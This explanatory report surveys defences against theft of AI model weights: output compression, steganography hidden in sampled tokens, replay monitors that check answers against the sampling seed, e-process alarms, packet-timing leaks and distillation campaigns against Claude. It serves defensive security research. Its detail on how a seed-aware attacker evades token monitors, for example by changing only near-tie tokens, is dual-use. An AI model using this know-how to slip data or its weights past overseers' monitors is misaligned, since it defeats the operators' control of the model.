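If a company compresses its answers, it can lower the cap without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to compress answers. In the first, the sender and the receiver run the same small model, which predicts each token of the answer. The better the prediction, the less the sender has to transmit. A token that the model gives a probability of *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 66.5% takes 0.6 bits and one at 9% takes 3.5 bits.

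An ordinary small model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, measured as uncompressed token numbers. Add-ons trained on the conversation's topic reduced this to 9%. The researchers also asked a large model to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible. The rewritten solutions compressed to 3% to 4% of the original size, compared with about 7% without the rewrite.

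In the earlier example, compressing 1,000 GB of daily answers to 9% of their size would allow a cap of 90 GB. A thief using the whole connection would then need 11 days instead of one to send out the terabyte. Compression also makes hidden data easier to notice. At 9%, an ordinary answer takes only one or two bits per token, while Brown and colleagues assume that a thief can hide up to five bits per word. An answer carrying that much hidden data would compress noticeably worse.

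The most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model asks ten yes-or-no questions about its own attempt at a problem, a stronger model answers them, and the small model revises its solution. On easier benchmarks, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only a stronger model had solved at first, and on harder ones it solved 7% to 38%.

These figures overstate how much ability passes through the ten bits. The stronger model had access to the correct solution when it answered. On several benchmarks, the small model also did nearly as well when it answered its own questions as it did with the stronger model's help. It recovered 19% alone and 23% with help on school maths problems, and 11% alone and 7% with help on the AIME mathematics competition.

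Compression also has practical drawbacks. The receiver needs its own copy of the small model outside the protected area, so the company has to choose a model it is willing to lose. Both copies must also calculate the same probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues warn that even a small rounding difference can make the rest of a message unreadable.

The thief can also compress the weights. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the result to work quickly, whereas a thief can accept a slow and expensive reconstruction. Brown and colleagues divide the weights into small groups and replace each group with the closest match from a list of patterns, so the thief has to send only the list and the number of the matching pattern for each group. They then repeat the process on the remaining error. Further training after the theft repairs some of the damage caused by compression.

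They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 made the file about 14 times smaller, which the paper rounds up to 16. After repair training on a billion tokens, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, down from 56.5% before compression. The score of a version with 7 billion weights fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, but that version received only a twentieth as much repair training.

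The paper's claim that thieves could compress a model up to 100-fold has less support. The researchers found that even a 160-fold reduction of a model with 70 billion weights left the reconstructed weights close to the originals, but they did not test how well the reconstructed model worked. A multiple-choice test and a measure of text prediction also do not show whether a stolen model could still carry out long, difficult tasks.

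If the 14-fold reduction carried over to a large model, the terabyte would shrink to about 71 GB. With a cap of 90 GB a day, a thief using the whole connection could send that in less than a day, so the thief's compression would cancel out the defender's. If the company already stored the weights compressed to 4 bits each, compressing them further to 1.15 bits would shrink the file only about 3.5 times.

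Defenders can do little to prevent this compression. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist it, but this made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They had more success with a hidden watermark, which helps an owner trace a stolen copy but does not slow the theft.

RAND advises companies to leave a large margin when they set limits. It recommends assuming that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, and that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. For a 1 TB model, this means setting the limit as if the thief needed 100 GB or less. RAND also notes that part of a model, perhaps a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

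### When large transfers are routine

Outbound traffic is easiest to limit when a service sends only text. A service that also sends images, speech and video needs a much higher cap, and these formats give a thief more data to hide the weights in. The table applies Brown and colleagues' formula to their 3.6 TB model, assuming 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of 10%.

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
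|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Assuming 32-fold compression favours the thief, since Qwen2-1.5B lost about eight points on MMLU at slightly milder compression. The type of traffic matters as much as the compression. With text alone and a 0.1% chance of detection per day, a thief would have a 0.2% chance of getting an uncompressed copy out unnoticed, but an 83% chance with a compressed one. The calculation assumes a fixed daily chance of detection, but a thief who sends more data would probably be easier to notice.

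The paper suggests keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers. This isn't possible if one model generates both text and video, because its servers have to send out both.

A company's data centres also regularly exchange large updates when they train a model together, and a stolen copy of the weights could be mistaken for one of these updates. The draft SL5 standard would require this traffic to be moved on physical media wherever it exceeded the cap. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible, and mention a daily exchange of disks as one speculative solution.

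Companies also copy finished models to new data centres. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy in advance. A security team can then check whether a large transfer is legitimate by comparing it with the list of approved copies.

### Secrets too small for a cap

A limit on volume protects only large files. At RAND's strict limit of 400 KB an hour, an attacker could send out a 256-bit encryption key in about a third of a second, and ten pages of a user's conversations in less than five minutes. A model's architecture, the design a thief needs to run the weights, is also small. RAND notes that an engineer could leak it from memory.

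The same applies to many research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can learn some of them just by seeing a screen.

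## Replaying a model's answers to find hidden data

A thief can hide pieces of a model's weights, or a short secret, in a server's answers even when the operator caps outbound traffic. Security researchers call this steganography. To detect it, the operator needs a way to tell whether the model would have given the same answers without interference.

### Filters for odd characters and improbable text

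The simplest check searches outgoing text for odd patterns, such as long runs of digits. It takes almost no computing power and catches a thief who sends the weights openly. Rinberg and colleagues point out that it is easy to evade, because a thief can encode the same data as ordinary words.

A perplexity filter looks for improbable text. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed running a small language model over everything that leaves the inference servers, and blocking or flagging any text the small model finds hard to predict. If the small model gives the *i*-th of *n* tokens the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then

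perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2. Tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a perplexity of about 50,000 or more.

Karvonen argued that such a filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If the operator let through 100 MB of flagged text a day, a thief using only that allowance would need 20,000 days to send two terabytes.

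This calculation leaves out data hidden in text that passes the filter. A language model picks its words partly at random, so most prompts have an enormous number of plausible answers. In the earlier example, three tokens had probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and a choice among them contains about 1.2 bits of randomness. An answer with 300 such choices has roughly 2<sup>360</sup> typical versions, and a perplexity filter would accept nearly all of them. A thief who controls which version the customer gets can use that choice to send data.

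A reader raised this objection in a comment on Karvonen's post and argued that the operator would do better to compress the text and cap its size. Karvonen replied that the filter would still force the thief to hide less data in each answer, but had no figures for how much less.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) later showed in *DiFR* that a test based on average predictability is easy to fool. They took a model whose weights had been cut to 4 bits each and adjusted its temperature until its text was, on average, as predictable as the original model's. The test could then barely distinguish the two models.

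### Rerunning an answer with its seed

Once the operator knows the sampling seed, most of this freedom disappears. For a given prompt and seed there is almost exactly one correct answer. Rinberg and colleagues use this in a monitor that works in four steps:

1. The API server, which passes messages between customers and the inference server, logs each prompt and answer with the seed, the model version and the code version.
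2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers and runs the same model on them.
3. For each position, it compares the token the customer received with the token the seed prescribes.
4. If the differences exceed a threshold, the security team investigates.

The verification server processes the prompt and the logged answer together in a single pass, and works out which token should have come next at each position, given the text up to that point. If it wrote a new answer instead, one early mismatch would spoil the rest of the comparison, because "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside" lead to different sentences. The single pass also typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as writing an answer does.

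The operator also only needs to check a small share of the traffic. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. A company that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at 2 KB per answer, sends 500 million answers a day, so the larger sample is 0.0025% of its daily traffic.

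A thief can tamper with fewer answers to avoid the sample, but this makes the theft slower. Tampering with one answer in a million would leave only 1 MB of text a day to hide data in. Even if the thief could use all of it, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 2,700 years.

### Repeating the random draw

To compare tokens, the verification server has to repeat the inference server's random draw exactly. The method described earlier adds up probabilities until they exceed a random number. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, uses a different method called the Gumbel-Max trick. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the seed yields a random number *g<sub>i</sub>* from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. The server multiplies this number by the temperature *T*, adds the token's score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and outputs the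 token with the highest total:

token = the *i* with the largest *z<sub>i</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>i</sub>*

Over many seeds, this method picks each token in proportion to its probability. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.3, 1.9 and −0.4. Adding these to the scores gives 2.3, 2.9 and −0.4, so the server outputs the second token, which has the highest total.

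### Why untampered servers also produce mismatches

The same seed always yields the same random numbers, but the scores often differ slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right. Each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, so the result is 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

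Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders. Even on a single server, the order can change with the number of requests it is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, also vary because the choice of subnetworks can depend on which other requests the server is processing.

Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, every run that had reached that point continued with the same token. When they repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, the figure was 99.8%.

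Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so Karvonen and colleagues measure how close each mismatch was to a tie. Their method, Token-DiFR, subtracts the total for the token the customer received from the total for the token the verifier expected. The difference is zero if the tokens match and small if rounding decided a near-tie.

More than 98% of tokens matched in the researchers' tests, but the size of the remaining differences depended on the chip and software. They verified answers from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on Nvidia's H200 chips. When the answers also came from an H200, only one token in 1,000 differed by more than about 0.01, compared with one in 1,000 differing by more than 4 when they came from an older A100. Answers from the same model running on Hugging Face's software library diverged more than answers from a version with 4-bit weights, and the researchers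 excluded these Hugging Face runs from their main baseline. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the chip and software made almost no difference.

An operator can reduce this noise by verifying answers on the same type of chip and software that produced them. Karvonen and colleagues note that some software always adds numbers in the same order, which removes much of the variation on a given type of chip. However, large services often use several types of chip.

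Replaying answers also reveals faults unrelated to theft. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks. Some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A replay could have caught such a bug early, which gives companies a second reason to pay for the system, but bugs like this also cause false alarms for a team looking for thieves.

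Karvonen and colleagues also tested a more sensitive method, which compares the model's internal calculations instead of its tokens. It detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. However, it can't detect hidden data, because a thief could write any text, have the correct model process it, and submit internal calculations that match.

### How much a thief can still send

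Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept more than one token at some positions, and a thief can exploit this to hide data in the answers. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most data that any method could send through answers the verifier accepts.

The paper describes the problem as a game. The attacker has one accomplice inside the server and another outside, and the two can agree on a plan in advance. In the basic version, both also know the seed. The insider receives a random secret *X* of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and produces an answer of at most *L* tokens. A detection rule, called the warden, either flags the answer or lets it through. If the answer gets through, the outsider reads it and tries to work out *X*. The attacker wins if the outsider names *X* correctly.

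A blind guess would be right with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. The warden is "(*α*, *ε*)-exfiltration secure" if it meets two conditions:

- it flags an untampered answer with probability at most *α*;
- no attacker wins with probability greater than 2<sup>−*n*</sup> + *ε*.

The paper's first theorem limits *ε*. Let |*S*| be the number of different answers the warden would accept for a given prompt and seed. Each accepted answer can identify at most one secret, so the accomplices can convey at most |*S*| of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible secrets.

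The size of |*S*| depends on how strict the warden is. For each answer, the warden estimates the probability that the seed and normal rounding would produce it. The less probable the answer, the more surprising it is, and the surprise in bits is −log<sub>2</sub> of that probability. Suppose the warden accepts an answer only if its surprise averages less than *τ* bits per token. An accepted answer of *L* tokens then has a probability of more than 2<sup>−*Lτ*</sup>. Since probabilities add up to at most 1, there can be no more than 2<sup>*Lτ*</sup> such answers. Therefore

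*ε* = (|*S*| − 1) / 2<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ (2<sup>*Lτ*</sup> − 1) / 2<sup>*n*</sup>

For an answer of 500 tokens and a limit of 0.1 bits per token, *Lτ* is 50, so the attacker can get about 50 bits past the warden in one answer. An attempt to send 100 bits would succeed about once in 2<sup>50</sup> tries.

The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-positive rate, *α* = *V*<sup>*L*</sup> × 2<sup>−*Lτ*</sup>, where *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This limit is no help in practice, because it falls below 1 only if *τ* is greater than log<sub>2</sub> *V*, which is about 16 bits, and a warden with a *τ* that high would let almost anything through. Operators therefore have to measure the false-positive rate in experiments.

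The paper proves a tighter limit that applies when the outsider does not know the seed and the server has little time to search for convenient answers. If 2% of positions allow a choice between two tokens, the attacker can send little more than 0.02 bits per token. The paper cautions that an attacker might find prompts that produce more of these positions.

### What the operator has to trust

The limits hold only under several assumptions:

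- The verification server runs its code correctly. A thief who controlled it could make every answer pass.
- The logs contain every message exactly as the customer received it. Otherwise a thief could send one answer and log another.
- The thief cannot predict or influence which answers the verification server will check.
- The verification server does not itself leak the weights. It only needs to send out its verdicts, so the operator can cap its traffic very tightly.
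- The attacker cannot choose or influence the seed. An attacker who could would be able to try different seeds until the model's untampered answer happened to carry the right message.
- Data can leave only through the text of the answers. The analysis does not cover stolen disks, developers' accounts or signals in the timing of messages.

The paper is inconsistent about whether attackers can control the seed. In its description of the attacker, outside users can choose seeds, but its appendix on trust assumes that no attacker can influence them. It is safer to follow the appendix, and the paper also recommends, as a defence, that companies not let users set seeds.

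A cryptographic proof that the server ran the model correctly would reduce the need for trust, but such proofs are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a proof system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

Data may leave through more than the text, because packet sizes and timing also carry information. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models as they answered questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions. Without decrypting anything, it trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the size and timing of the packets. For 17 of the models, it estimates that an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one. This estimate extrapolates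 from a test with far fewer unrelated conversations for each money-laundering one. Adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting fake packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. The attacker in this study only listens to traffic from untampered servers. A compromised server could vary the size or timing of its packets to leak data, and a replay that compares only tokens would not detect it.

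### Results on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested their method on two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position and converted the count into bits, without actually hiding any data in the answers. A position can carry no hidden data if it has one acceptable token, one bit if it has two, and two bits if it has four.

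The verifier sorts tokens into three classes. A token is "safe" if the seed and normal rounding could plausibly have produced it. Otherwise, the verifier ranks it by the model's original scores, before the random numbers are applied. The token is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, for instance among the first eight, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower. The ranking is needed because the measure of plausibility sometimes fails. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it gave about 0.1% of correct tokens the worst possible rating. A suspicious token chosen from the top eight can carry at most three bits, while a token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary can carry about 16.

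On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method left a thief with less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which slows theft at least 200-fold. For a 1 TB model, the paper estimates that theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives the daily traffic in this example as "1000Gb", which would normally mean gigabits. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take eight days even without the monitor. The paper's estimate of one day is right only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes, which matches the terabyte a day assumed elsewhere in the paper.

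The false-positive rate is 10<sup>−2</sup> (one token in 100) in the abstract but 10<sup>−2</sup> percent (one in 10,000) in the list of contributions. The results graphs show the rate in percent, which supports the lower figure.

The difference matters because the rate applies to single tokens. If errors are independent, a rate of one in 10,000 means that about 5% of untampered 500-token answers contain a token wrongly classed as dangerous. At a rate of one in 100, more than 99% would. The rate also excludes correct tokens that the verifier classes as suspicious rather than dangerous. In the main results, the researchers allowed up to 0.5% of all tokens to fall into this group.

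The 200-fold slowdown is also relative to a thief who faces no checks and can use all 16 bits of every token, half a percent of which is 0.08 bits. A thief whose answers already have to read like normal text starts from a much lower rate, at most 1.2 bits per token in the three-token example, so a limit of 0.08 bits would slow that thief only about 15-fold. However, 0.08 bits is the theoretical maximum, and the researchers expect real thieves to achieve much less.

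Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up answers in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. To replay such an answer, the verifier needs a record of how the server chose each token. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could give a thief more room to hide data.

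### Adding up evidence across answers

Rating each token does not determine when to raise an alarm, and Rinberg and colleagues left that decision to the company running the system. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a rule that combines weak evidence from many answers into a running total, of a kind statisticians call an e-process.

Rounding mainly changes tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, and the rule relies on this. For each position, the verifier calculates the winning token's lead over the runner-up. In untampered answers, between 10% and 40% of the tokens with the smallest leads were mismatches, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those with the largest leads.

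For each answer, the monitor records which of seven events occurred. The first is any mismatch. The other six are mismatches where the winner led by at least a set amount, which rises from about 0.04 for the second event to about 2.2 for the seventh.

Before monitoring starts, the operator has to find out how often each event occurs in untampered answers. The researchers used 125 answers to set the required leads and another 125 to measure how often the events occurred. A small sample can make an event look rarer than it is, so they used a cautious upper estimate, *q*, of each event's frequency.

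The evidence for each event starts at 1. After every answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The number *λ* controls how strongly the monitor reacts. It depends only on earlier answers, and it is zero unless the event has been occurring more often than *q*.

Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 4. An answer with the event multiplies the evidence by 4.6, and an answer without it by 0.6. If the event occurs in 10% of answers, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1, so the evidence is not expected to grow. If tampering makes the event occur in half the answers, ten answers multiply the evidence by about 160. The monitor averages the evidence for all seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

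The number 200 comes from a theorem about gambling. Someone who starts with $1, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. Likewise, if the answers are untampered, the evidence has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. The researchers allow another 0.5% for the chance that one of the initial estimates was too low, so the total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, even though the monitor checks the evidence after every answer.

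This guarantee applies to one stream of answers, so a company that ran a separate monitor on each of 1,000 servers could expect up to ten of them to raise a false alarm eventually. The guarantee also requires the same mix of prompts, the same model and the same equipment as in the initial measurements, so the operator may have to repeat those measurements after a software update. If an intruder had already compromised the server when the operator took those measurements, the monitor would treat the leak as normal.

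### Two attackers, four models

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated two attackers. The weaker one does not know the seed, so it cannot tell where a mismatch would look like a rounding error. The stronger one knows the seed and changes tokens only at near-ties. The researchers tested the stronger attacker at three rates for each model, with rates across all models ranging from 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token. For each test, they drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers.

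| Model | Untampered answers with a mismatch | Weaker attacker: median answers before alarm | Stronger attacker: sequences detected at low / middle / high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The monitor detected the weaker attacker in every sequence. It raised no false alarms, but this adds little to the mathematical guarantee, because each model's untampered sequences all came from the same pool of 250 answers.

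Results for the stronger attacker depended on the model. Untampered answers from two mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, contained more mismatches where the winner had a clear lead, so an attacker who changes only near-ties adds little that looks unusual. The researchers caution that four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

The stronger attacker is probably more realistic. A server normally uses the seed to pick tokens, so an intruder with full control of the server would know the seed. To keep the seed secret, the company would have to move the final choice of token to a separate, protected component.

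Companies can also make hidden data harder to read. In both simulated attacks, the receiver needs the API to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Anthropic's API does not offer these, and Google has marked the option as deprecated for its Gemini 3 models. Withholding these probabilities would block the attacks as tested, but a slower method could still work from the text alone.

The researchers also tested the three classes proposed by Rinberg and colleagues, using a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm in 98.4% to 100% of untampered sequences, because rounding errors occasionally produced a lower-ranked token, which counted as dangerous. The rule never detected the weaker attacker, who used only tokens that the model ranked highly, which the verifier classed as suspicious at worst.

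The false-positive rate explains why there were so many false alarms. The 250 untampered answers from Llama-3.2-3B contained about 52,000 tokens, so one error per 10,000 tokens would produce about five false alarms. The problem is mainly the alarm rule, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose themselves. Rinberg and colleagues suggest other uses for the classes, such as holding back an answer that fails the check and generating it again. A false alarm would then use some computing time and cause a short delay, but no analyst would have to investigate it.

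### A terabyte of weights and a 256-bit key

At 0.03 bits per token, a thief needs about 270 trillion tokens to send a terabyte of weights. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues put the output of inference servers at about 1 TB of tokens a day, which is 500 billion tokens at 16 bits each. The theft would take about 530 days if the thief tampered with every answer, or about 146 years if the thief tampered with 1% of them. If the thief could first shrink the weights 14-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, these times would fall to 38 days and about 10 years.

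Sending a 256-bit encryption key takes only about 8,500 tokens at the same rate, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor took a median of 85 answers to detect the stronger attacker at 0.026 bits per token. Based on the average length of the test answers, the attacker could have sent nearly 1,000 bits by then, almost enough for four keys.

Even the weaker attacker could have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits before the alarm went off, depending on the model. That is enough for a whole key on three of the four models. These figures are upper estimates, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues calculated the attacker's rate under ideal conditions and did not measure an actual transfer.

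## Copying a model through mass queries: the campaigns against Claude

A company that collects enough of a rival model's answers can copy that model's abilities by distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with its Claude models for this purpose.

Neither a cap on outbound traffic nor a replay of the answers would have caught these campaigns. At 2 KB per answer, 16 million answers take up 32 GB, about 3% of one day's output for a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day. A replay would find no mismatches, because the servers gave the answers they should have given. The provider has to work out who is receiving the answers and why, mainly from how the accounts behave.

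### How permitted answers train another model

The copying company saves each prompt *x* with the teacher's answer *y* and adjusts the student until it gives that answer a high probability. Training reduces

loss = −Σ<sub>t</sub> ln *q*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

where *q* is the student's probability for each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the student gives a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the loss, and one at 90% adds only 0.1.

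The student model can learn from every token of the teacher model's answer, so long answers are more useful than short ones. The final answer to a maths problem might be three tokens, while the working might run to several hundred and also shows the student how to reach the answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) makes this point about rich outputs in general and gives written-out reasoning as a particularly visible case. The teacher can also help in other ways, such as grading the student's attempts or writing practice tasks.

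Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, while distillation produces a student model that only approximates the original and learns mainly from the questions its owner thought to ask. The student does not inherit the original's safeguards, however, and it can gain abilities that those questions barely touched. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports from the company's own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either.

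*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces research on such copying back to 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models with a moderate number of API queries. Others extended the method to image classifiers and then to language and translation systems. In 2024, researchers used carefully designed queries to recover part of the weights of commercial language models, so an API does not completely protect a model's weights.

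### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's February disclosure gives these figures:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning |
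| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The post includes none of this evidence and no response from the three laboratories, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic also uses the findings to argue for US export controls on chips, which gives it a reason to stress their scale. According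 to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through proxy services. These services resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts, some opened with stolen cards or credentials. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

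The signatures that Anthropic names all have innocent counterparts:

| Signature | What Anthropic observed | Legitimate use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow ability | Variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts | An app that puts every customer's question into the same template; a benchmark run |
| Requests for written-out reasoning | Prompts asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step | A tutoring service; research on how models reason |
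| Shared payment methods | DeepSeek accounts with payment details in common | A company paying for its employees' accounts |
| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek accounts sending traffic in identical, coordinated patterns | Jobs scheduled to run overnight |

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights supported by complete and transparent reasoning. A business customer might write the same prompt, but it becomes suspicious when it is repeated across supposedly unrelated accounts.

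A combination of signatures is stronger evidence than any one of them. If a shared payment card is 20 times as common among copiers as among honest customers, and synchronised timing is 50 times as common, the two together would be 1,000 times as common if they were independent. The true ratio is lower because they are not independent. For example, an honest firm that pays for 200 employees' accounts and runs its reports at midnight shows both.

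### What a limit per account misses

The three campaigns made 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic does not give the length of the campaigns, but a programmer working with Claude every day could easily reach that number. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account. To hold the campaigns to a million exchanges in total, Anthropic would have had to cut off every account after about 42, which would also have driven away most of its paying customers.

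The average conceals large differences. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which means more than 3,400 each. Figures that Anthropic published in September for later campaigns show how far the daily load on an account can vary:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
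| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days of relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The Zhipu average assumes that all the exchanges Anthropic counted went through those 273 accounts. A volume limit might have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but it could not have affected Moonshot's relay, because a typical account there sent fewer requests than many people send in one short session.

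### Linking accounts to one another

If 500 accounts each send 20 requests a day, none of them stands out. A provider that discovers they share ten payment cards and one prompt template can treat them as a single customer sending 10,000 nearly identical requests a day.

Timing can reveal such a link even when every account has its own card. If two unrelated accounts are each active for 144 of the day's 1,440 minutes and spread their work evenly, they would both be active at the same time for about 14 minutes. If two such accounts keep to the same eight-hour working day, the expected overlap rises to about 43 minutes, so the provider has to allow for office hours before treating an overlap as suspicious. An overlap of 120 minutes would be hard to explain by chance.

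*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) looks for traces of the dispatcher, the program that spreads requests across a list of access keys. In the provider's logs, keys close together on the list tend to be busy at the same time, while keys far apart rarely are. The number of busy keys also stays unusually steady, whereas the number of independent customers normally rises and falls as they come and go.

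Comparing every account with every other one can also produce many false alarms. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly linked only one unrelated pair in a million would produce 500,000 false links. A few of these could make honest customers look like a network. A provider can reduce the number of false links by comparing only accounts that have something in common, such as a payment card or a way of signing up.

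Fraudulent accounts can be detected from how they sign up. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, analysed a tool that creates free accounts in bulk and pools them behind one proxy, which gets around the limit on each account. The tool forges a randomised browser fingerprint, the set of technical details by which a website recognises a device. Dekker argues that this randomisation can help defenders catch the accounts.

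Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but it has not explained how they work. In September it added that it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so by linking accounts Anthropic may identify a proxy service but not its client.

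### Google's disclosure

Google published its own account eleven days before Anthropic did. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to extract abilities from Google's models, without naming them. In the one case it details, someone sent over 100,000 prompts to obtain the full reasoning of Google's Gemini model, which users normally see only as a summary. The prompts told Gemini to write its reasoning in the same language as the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

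Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk", which is a weaker claim than saying they stopped it. Google does not give the number of accounts, the share of prompts that got through or any error rates. The figure of 100,000 prompts covers a single case, so it is not evidence that Google faced less copying than Anthropic.

Google also mentions real-time defences that can make its answers less useful for training a student model. Such defences can help even when the provider is unsure who is asking, but a false alarm gives an honest customer a worse answer without any sign that something is wrong.

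### Detectors tested on text queries

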